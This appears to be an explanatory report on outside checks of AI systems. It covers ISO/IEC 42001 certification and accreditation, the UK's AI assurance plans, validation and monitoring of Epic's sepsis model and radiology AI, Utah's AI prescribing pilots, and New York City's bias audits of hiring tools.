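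ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to have competent auditors, a complaints procedure and safeguards for impartiality. A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems, and it must wait at least two years after carrying out a client's internal audits before certifying that client. As in most of the industry, the client chooses and pays the certifier.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. An experienced factory auditor might not notice that a supplier had tested its agent on the same conversations it used to train it. The rules on audit time make it harder for a certifier to win clients by offering an implausibly short audit.

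The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) is the American counterpart of UKAS. An accreditor reads a certifier's files and also conducts witnessed assessments, in which its assessors watch the certifier's auditors audit a real client.

In September 2025, UKAS was conducting witnessed assessments for ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain, the United States, China and India. It had set up a technical advisory committee and hired AI specialists. Seven certifiers, including BSI and Schellman, were close to completing the accreditation process, and 12 more were working on their applications. The standard was then 21 months old, so any certificate a British company obtained in the standard's first year or so could not have been issued under UKAS accreditation.

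Witnessing gives the accreditor direct evidence of how auditors behave, but it can cover only a few audits. Suppose a certifier does 200 audits a year, a tenth of them carelessly, and the accreditor watches two at random. It has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of seeing a careless one. The true chance is probably lower, since auditors take more care when someone is watching. Reading 20 files at random would raise the chance of picking at least one careless audit to about 88%, although the file may not show that the audit was careless.

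Accreditors, like certifiers, are paid by the organisations they assess, and a certifier with international business may be able to choose between accreditors. An arrangement set up by the International Accreditation Forum is meant to keep accreditors' standards similar. A team from other accreditors periodically examines each accreditor's files and watches it assess certifiers. Accreditors that pass agree to recognise each other's work, so a certificate from an ANAB-accredited certifier should be as credible in London as one from a UKAS-accredited certifier.

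These evaluations are years apart and cover all of an accreditor's work on management systems, of which AI is a small and recent part. The evaluators also have a reason to be lenient, because a team from the accreditor they are judging may one day evaluate their own.

### Complaints, suspensions and fake or unaccredited certificates

A retailer that discovers the overpayments would normally complain to the supplier first, and the certifier should see that complaint at its next visit. The retailer can also complain directly to the certifier, which can audit the supplier at short notice. If the certifier ignores the complaint, the retailer can go to the accreditor. Neither the certifier nor the accreditor will recover the retailer's money. The certifier investigates whether the management system failed, and the accreditor investigates whether the certifier followed its rules.

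A certifier can suspend a certificate if the supplier's management system has failed persistently or seriously, or if the supplier refuses an audit. Suspension normally lasts no more than six months, during which the certificate is invalid and the supplier must stop advertising it. If the supplier doesn't fix the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The refund agent can keep running throughout, unless the retailer's contract depends on the certificate.

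If an accreditor suspends a certifier or withdraws its accreditation, the certifier's clients may have to find another.

Nothing in the standard stops a company from selling certificates without accreditation. A retailer can check the supplier's certificate in a few steps:

- **Look for the accreditor's mark.** The certificate should name both the certifier and the accreditor.
- **Find the certifier in the accreditor's own register.** Its accreditation must cover ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier with accreditation for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, might sell AI certificates outside it.
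- **Confirm the certificate's status.** The certifier has to say, on request, whether a certificate is valid. UKAS's CertCheck and the international database IAF CertSearch also help.
- **Read the scope.** It should include the team and activities behind the refund agent.

A supplier that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified agent" misdescribes its certificate, which covers the supplier's management system rather than the agent. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids using a management-system mark in a way that suggests a product is certified. The certifier is also not acting as a notified body, an assessor designated under EU law to examine certain high-risk AI systems.

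### A method that also grades results

Kim and colleagues designed an assessment that grades an AI system's results separately from the process that produced them. They regard ISO/IEC 42001 as mainly a tool for organisations to govern themselves.

Their assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, and the communities it affects. The assessor interviews these groups about seven stages of the system's life, from the original business case to monitoring, and collects data, code, models and documents. A table of criteria defines four grades for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For the refund agent, one grade might reflect how carefully the supplier tested it and another how many of the test refunds were correct.

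The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means that the assessor had too little access to judge, and the other three range from failing basic industry expectations to meeting best current practice. A buyer could easily miss such a lack of access in a certificate that shows only that an organisation passed.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned, and they interviewed four employees. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people, including three users.

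The interviews revealed faults that a check of paperwork could miss. The document-tagging project went ahead because the business was keen to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Its developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, and its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on it, and knowledge was lost when people left.

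These are serious faults, and outsiders found them using interviews of one or two hours. But nobody had an independent list of what was wrong with either system, so we can't tell from the trials how many faults the method missed. Kim and colleagues also used the first trial to write the criteria and revise the questions, so the housing tool is the fairer test. Even two complete successes would be weak evidence about other systems, because a method that worked on only half of all systems would succeed on two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time.

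The largest gap is in the grading of results, which distinguishes this method from a management-system audit. Kim and colleagues never tested it on real results because they did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documents. They also interviewed nobody from the affected communities and did not follow either organisation to see whether it improved. They acknowledge that finding this out would take a randomised study over several years.

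The researchers then interviewed six experts, three from large financial companies, two from car manufacturing and one from a non-profit. Each saw a ten-minute presentation and gave an opinion. Most considered the method sound and easy to learn, but none had used it, and the researchers had found them through their own contacts. One called it too high-level. Another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and three wanted changes for companies that build on another developer's model, as the refund agent's supplier probably does.

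Kim and colleagues' method could give a supplier an embarrassing grade, so suppliers may avoid it unless customers, insurers or regulators insist. One expert could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with volunteering for such an assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage because it gives suppliers a certificate they can show to customers. PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund Kim and colleagues' research through a university centre.

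### Three ways to check assurance firms

The chain of accreditors works for ISO/IEC 42001 because auditors have a written standard to audit against. Many assurance firms sell services without such a standard, such as testing a refund agent for overpayments. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government proposed a way to check these firms too. It cited research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

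The roadmap compares three options:

| Option | What the checker examines | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | A person's skills and conduct | No agreed list of skills and few suitable courses |
| Certify assessment processes | A method, such as a bias audit | New standards and little agreement on good practice |
| Accredit assurance firms | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Few standards and very different kinds of service |

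Certifying a process would show the retailer that a firm's method for testing agents meets a published standard, whoever carries it out. The government worried about cost and delay. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of computer products, takes six months to a year on average, and many companies in a 2021 survey had decided against it because of its price. A certified method is also hard to change when researchers find a better one. If experts still disagree about how to test an agent, certifying one method could wrongly suggest that they agree.

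Accreditation would examine the whole firm, including its impartiality, and could help British firms sell abroad. The government judged it premature because the firms' services vary so much that a single set of requirements would be hard to write. UKAS's work on ISO/IEC 42001 was an exception, but the government considered its scope limited. As a nearer-term step, the government suggested that assurance firms could have their own management systems certified.

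The government therefore chose to start with professionals rather than firms. A person can learn skills that apply to several services, and accreditors will eventually need a definition of competence to judge firms against. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity workers, also offered a model. But the government thought it was too early for a regulated professional body. It wanted a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills before any register, and suggested starting with AI auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

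This order makes sense for competence, but it does less for independence. A registered auditor still works for a firm that the client pays, and the firm decides how many days the audit gets. American accountants have licences, ethics rules and peer review, yet the AICPA still had to warn its reviewers about copied SOC 2 reports. A register would at least let someone remove a dishonest auditor, if buyers refuse to hire auditors who aren't on it.

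### How large the market might become

The government's roadmap estimates that the industry employs 12,500 people and had a gross value added of £1.01 billion in 2024, which is the value of what it produced minus the goods and services it used up. The roadmap also gives two counts of companies, more than 524 "operating in the market" and an earlier estimate of 161 British assurance firms, so the total depends heavily on what counts as assurance. Third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the industry, so most of the £1 billion does not pay for independent checks.

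The forecast is less certain. The government estimates that the industry could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats this figure but also quotes a techUK director who thinks the market could grow six-fold over the next decade, or about 20% a year. That would bring it to about £6 billion, a third of the government's figure.

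### The consortium and the innovation fund

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's centre for measurement science. Its first term is one year. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, it should produce five things in that time:

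- a description of the skills that assurance work requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that clients should give their assessors
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify or register its members

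The information requirements could matter most to a retailer hiring an assessor. If they required payment records as well as conversation logs for a test of a refund agent, a supplier would find it harder to hand over only the logs.

Several members have an interest in the outcome. BCS already runs certification schemes, and it had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the government chose that option. BSI sells audits, and UKAS charges for accreditation. The government could hardly have left these organisations out, because they have much of the relevant expertise, but the code will be more credible if people without services to sell help to write it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, is one of the few founding members that don't sell services.

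By September 2026, the consortium was still working on the code, the skills and the information requirements, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for an event that month. The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund seems to be running late. Under the roadmap, the first round was due to open in spring 2026, but the notice still described the fund as opening for applications. NPL has launched a Centre for AI Measurement to support the fund's aims. Better measurement would help buyers, who can't compare two firms' test results if each firm defines an error differently.

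### Whether the plan survived the change of government

The roadmap belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, to the Cabinet Office, but did not specify who would take over AI assurance. In September, ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026).

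The work has continued despite this. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, is still the AI minister and now works across the prime minister's office and the business department. BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference on 24 September that BCS was leading the government's consortium (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), published on 30 November, describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway".

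BCS and techUK are delivering the plan, so they have reason to describe it favourably. Their statements are good evidence that the government has not cancelled it, but weaker evidence that it is on schedule. techUK was still asking the government to map where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it. The consortium's first term ends around June 2027, when ministers will have to decide whether to renew it.

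## Clinical AI monitored after it enters hospital use

A hospital can often learn whether an AI tool was right by reading the patient's record a few days later. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers did this for the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals were already using. The software company Epic includes the model in its electronic health records. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

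### The 2021 study at Michigan Medicine

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They described their work as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

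The researchers combined two definitions of sepsis. One used the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria. The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. Under the combined definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (about 7%) involved sepsis.

The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers counted an alert when the score reached 6, which was Michigan Medicine's threshold and within Epic's recommended range.

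| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

These counts give the four usual measures of a medical test:

- sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases with an alert: 843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%
- specificity, the share of other cases without an alert: 29,775 / 35,903 ≈ 83%
- positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%
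- negative predictive value, the share of cases without an alert that were free of sepsis: 29,775 / 31,484 ≈ 95%

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that never raised an alert would score 93%. Staff would also have had to assess about 22 new patients a day to find two or three with sepsis, even if they had looked only at each patient's first alert.

All four measures depend on the threshold, so the researchers also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which assesses the model across every threshold. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sepsis case a higher score than a randomly chosen case without sepsis. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The Epic model achieved 0.63, while Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83.

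Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so it raised about 38 alerts for each patient it might have helped. Those 183 patients were 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, a figure sometimes misreported in summaries of the study as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed.

### Epic's response and the later evidence

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's claim that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its full formula.

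A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. It could not have raised the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. This first version of the model had fixed coefficients, so a hospital could change the alert threshold but not how the model ranked patients.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on such data can do well by predicting what doctors already suspect.

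Later research supported this explanation. In a study of 77,582 hospitalisations, the model's AUROC was 0.62, but it fell to 0.47 when researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians had recognised the illness. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares that result to a coin toss. One cause may be that the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's prescription could raise the patient's score. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

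But ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) offers favourable evidence, reporting that patients whose physicians received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. An inaccurate alert system can still help if physicians act quickly on its correct alerts.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, using scores it produced in live use between 2023 and 2025. The old version ran silently in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

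| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among the four systems. The second row uses thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The new version was better at every site. For the cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

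The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before the hospital had a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the other 70%, it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients.

Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

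### What a hospital has to measure

The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected. Even a suitable threshold may stop working when the hospital's patients or equipment change.

Hospitals can monitor a model's inputs without waiting for diagnoses. A new scanner, a software upgrade, a slower laboratory or an epidemic can change the data that reach the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had a very different mix of patients. Michigan Medicine paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020.

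Hospitals can also measure alert volume immediately, but the total depends on whether they count alerts or patients. At Michigan, a typical patient in the four-system study received 93 scores. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as an alert, instead of counting each patient once. By that count, staff at the four systems would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but not the share that were false.

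The hospital also needs to record whether anyone saw each alert, how soon clinicians examined the patient, and whether they ordered a test or dismissed the warning. If nurses dismiss almost every alert, even an accurate model may achieve nothing. These records would also show whether doctors had usually started treatment before the alert arrived.

Average accuracy can hide worse results for some patients. The four-system study compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis. But some groups were too small for firm conclusions. MetroHealth in Ohio, for example, had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. If the model caught 60% of them, its true sensitivity for Asian patients could plausibly be from about 42% to 78%. A hospital can pool its data with other hospitals' data, but the pooled result may not hold locally.

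### Why live accuracy is hard to measure

The remaining task is to compare the model's output with the patient's eventual diagnosis. A radiologist may confirm a bleed on a brain scan within the hour, but a cancer that the tool missed might not be diagnosed for a year, and then possibly at another hospital.

Patients whom a tool flags also get more follow-up tests than other patients. Suppose 20 patients have a cancer and the tool flags 12 of them. If only 2 of the 8 missed cancers appear in the hospital's records that year, the tool seems to have caught 12 of 14 (86%), when it actually caught 12 of 20 (60%).

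Effective treatment can also make a model look less accurate, because it can prevent the outcome that the hospital uses to judge the alert. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors respond quickly and prevent 8 of those cases, the records show only 12, so the model seems to have been right 12% of the time instead of 20%.

Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. The four-system study counted an infection as suspected when a doctor ordered a culture and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. If doctors respond this way to 10 patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, the records will show 10 false cases of sepsis. With both effects, the records would show 22 cases, which is close to the true 20 only by coincidence.

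Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced the diagnoses and inflated the model's apparent accuracy. They counter that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. The second argument is stronger, because a stable sepsis rate could mean either that alerts had little influence or that prevented cases and false diagnoses roughly cancelled out. Their definition also leaves out untreated patients with sepsis, whom a warning system most needs to find.

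One solution is to run the model for a while with its alerts hidden from clinicians, as in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The four health systems could not do this for both versions because their staff depended on the alerts. A hospital that is unsure whether alerts help could instead show them for a random half of patients and compare deaths and treatment times. It could also have doctors review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never triggered an alert.

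### A national registry for radiology AI

Few hospitals have a research team like Michigan's. The American College of Radiology (ACR) offers some of this monitoring through Assess-AI, a registry it launched in November 2024. By May 2026, Assess-AI covered 12 uses of AI, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and broken necks, according to an ACR announcement carried by The ICE Community, a medical-imaging trade site.

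According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, software at the hospital sends the registry the AI tool's result, the radiologist's written report, details of the scan, and the patient's demographics. The hospital first removes identifying information, except the date of the scan. A large language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found a bleed. The registry compares that answer with the AI tool's result and calculates how often they agree.

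ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. If the language model misreads 1% of reports, a hospital with 1,000 scans would see about ten false disagreements. ACR says it tests its prompts and monitors the models, but gives no error rate. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explores using several language models to read the reports, which might catch some of these mistakes.

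Even a perfect reading of the report would show only what the radiologist thought. The radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing the report, or both may have missed the same bleed. Agreement can also be high by chance. If 5% of scans show a bleed, a broken tool that never reports one would still agree with an accurate radiologist 95% of the time, so a hospital should check agreement separately for scans with and without a bleed.

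The registry is probably most useful for spotting changes. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose agreement rate dips after a scanner upgrade. The hospital can filter its results by scanner and software version to find the cause, then open individual cases to see the scan, the report and the AI's result together. Two of the three authors work for ACR, and the paper does not report how often hospitals have found real faults this way.

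Assess-AI gives its results to the hospital but cannot switch off a tool. The hospital decides whether to pause the tool or return to an earlier version. The monthly reviews that Coombs and colleagues recommend would also be too slow to protect patients treated in the first weeks of a fault.

The hospital pays a $500 registration fee and then between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on its number of radiologists and imaging sites. It has less reason to want a lenient checker than when it buys a certificate, because the registry does not issue a pass or fail. But outsiders may never learn of a bad result. Each hospital sees its own figures, while the national dashboard is anonymous and combines all the vendors' tools, according to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*. A hospital could not use that dashboard to compare the performance of two brain-bleed detectors.

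### Certificates for hospitals

In American health care, "accreditation" usually means that an outside body has approved a hospital or department. An accredited hospital is therefore like a supplier certified under ISO/IEC 42001, not like the accredited body that certifies suppliers.

Several bodies have started to offer approval of this kind for AI:

| Programme | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
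|---|---|---|
| ACR recognition (ARCH-AI) | Radiology departments' own statements about their AI governance | In use |
| ACR accreditation | Radiology departments' governance, deployment and monitoring of AI | Ten pilot sites planned for 2027 |
| Joint Commission certification | Health care organisations' responsible use of AI | First health system certified by August 2026 |
| URAC accreditation | Health care companies' AI governance | First three awarded by August 2026 |

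ARCH-AI provides the weakest outside evidence because ACR recognises departments on their own attestation that they have an AI committee, an inventory of their AI tools, local testing and continuing monitoring. According to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026), the new accreditation programme that ACR launched in December is meant to evaluate those arrangements, but it has no results yet. In May, ACR also approved a practice guideline under which departments should set "stop rules" in advance for when to stop using a tool.

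In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance recommended that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools and voluntarily report safety problems. The Joint Commission's certification followed in 2026, and Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it, according to *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026).

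Joint Commission leaders say in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) that the certification should work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. To suit both, it probably has to leave many decisions to each organisation, such as how many missed diagnoses to accept. A certified hospital could then have a working AI committee and still run a poor sepsis model, much as a supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can run a poor refund agent.

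The Joint Commission can refuse a certificate, but the hospital decides whether to turn off a tool. The federal Medicare agency reviews the Joint Commission's ordinary hospital accreditation. The AI certificate is a separate, voluntary product, so a hospital should not assume that it has had a similar review.

These programmes reveal little about a fault that affects many hospitals at once. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reports from several hospitals could reveal a bad software update sooner than any one hospital would find it. But someone first has to recognise the error, and when a sepsis warning never comes, it can look as if the patient simply got worse.

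### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which physicians check an AI less as it handles more patients. In October 2026, the state let Nolla Health's AI write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

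Only the first stage can prevent a bad prescription from reaching the patient, but it is too short to find uncommon errors. The table assumes one prescription per patient, a physician who notices every error, and a weekly sample of 20, chosen for illustration.

| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if none are found |
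|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1–100 | 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| Patients 101–500 | 400 | 98% | 33% | 0.7% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | 18% | 2% | 14% |

The last column uses a 95% confidence level, so an AI that makes no mistakes with its first 100 patients could still be wrong for 3 in 100 when the physician stops approving its prescriptions in advance.

A weekly sample can catch a serious failure fairly quickly. If an update made 5% of prescriptions wrong, a weekly sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including a wrong one in the first week and an 87% chance within two. If only 1% were wrong, it would take about 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance. If Nolla were treating 1,000 new patients a week, about 150 would have received a wrong prescription in that time. A sample that grows with the number of patients would find such errors sooner.

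Physicians will also miss some errors. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and physicians notice 80% of those errors, the chance of finding at least one in the first stage falls from 63% to 55%. Some harm, such as a skin reaction, appears only after the patient starts treatment, so even a careful review of the prescription could not detect it. Most topical acne treatments carry small risks, which makes this a reasonable place to experiment, but good results would be weak evidence about an AI that prescribes heart drugs.

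Another Utah pilot, in which Legion's AI renews prescriptions, sets a pass mark for each stage. A physician must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. If physicians disagreed with an AI 3% of the time on average, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck and almost no chance of passing the second. The second stage is therefore the stricter test, though the physician reviews those decisions only afterwards.

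### Who sees Utah's results

The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its own system. If Nolla also employs the physicians who review the prescriptions, their review is a first-party check. The state adds some outside scrutiny. To meet its reporting and evaluation duties, Nolla can share data with Utah's AI office, the state's professional licensing division and outside auditors vetted by the AI office. Individual patient data must be de-identified before auditors see it.

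The agreement states that it is not an endorsement by Utah and forbids Nolla from implying otherwise in its advertising. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical or medical harm, so an injured patient may still be able to sue.

A dispute over an earlier pilot shows how the state uses its power to intervene. Doctronic's AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions in Utah since January 2026. On 20 April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill needs a new clinical decision, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that nobody had consulted it before the pilot began.

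The AI office refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill decision and that Doctronic had to submit detailed monthly reports. This reply addressed the immediate risk well, but it will no longer apply in the pilot's later stages, when the office will have to rely on those reports and on samples.

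## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

New York City imposes the same duties on every employer that uses certain kinds of hiring software, whereas Utah negotiates terms with one AI company at a time. The duties include an annual audit of whether the software favours applicants of one sex or race. The New York City Council set them in *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

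### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or rank people when an employer screens job applicants or employees for promotion. It exempts ordinary tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

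If a retailer ranks applicants for its New York shops by a software score worth 60% and an interview worth 40%, the law covers the software because the score outweighs the interview. If the retailer changed the weights to 50% each, applicants would get the same scores, but the law would no longer cover the software unless the retailer also used the scores to overrule its staff.

An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it at least once a year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to offer an alternative unless another law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant. Other applicants who object to the tool may have to apply elsewhere, even though DLA Piper describes candidates as having a right to opt out.

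The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so employers can't easily calculate how much they could be fined.

### Who can audit, and with what data

DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement who has had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor. The definition does not require a licence or training in statistics.

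Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. They can pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records, according to CIO Dive, or if it has never used the tool, according to National Law Review.

Pooling data from several employers makes audits possible for small ones, but it can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them the tool selects 50 men and 50 women, and at the tenth it selects 50 men and 25 women. In the pooled data, it selects 50% of men and 47.5% of women. The tenth employer could publish that result even though the tool selected its female applicants at half the rate of its male applicants.

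If there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data instead, and the rules let the auditor decide where to get it. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024. About 16% of the published reports used test data. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results were unrelated to how the tool treated real people.

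### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the selection rates are 0.4 and 0.6. The men's impact ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

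When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. But few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives both groups a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every score, because employers set different cut-offs.

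### Why there is no pass mark

American employers often compare impact ratios with 0.8. Under the federal "four-fifths rule", a lower ratio is generally a sign that a hiring practice may be discriminatory and needs investigation. The women's ratio of 0.67 would fall below that threshold. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the figure but does not require it to fix the tool or stop using it.

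The law relies on publicity, which is meant to steer applicants away from employers with poor results and so would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. Other authorities, including the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the city's Commission on Human Rights, decide whether an employer has discriminated. Illinois takes a more direct approach. Since January 2026, using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation there, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

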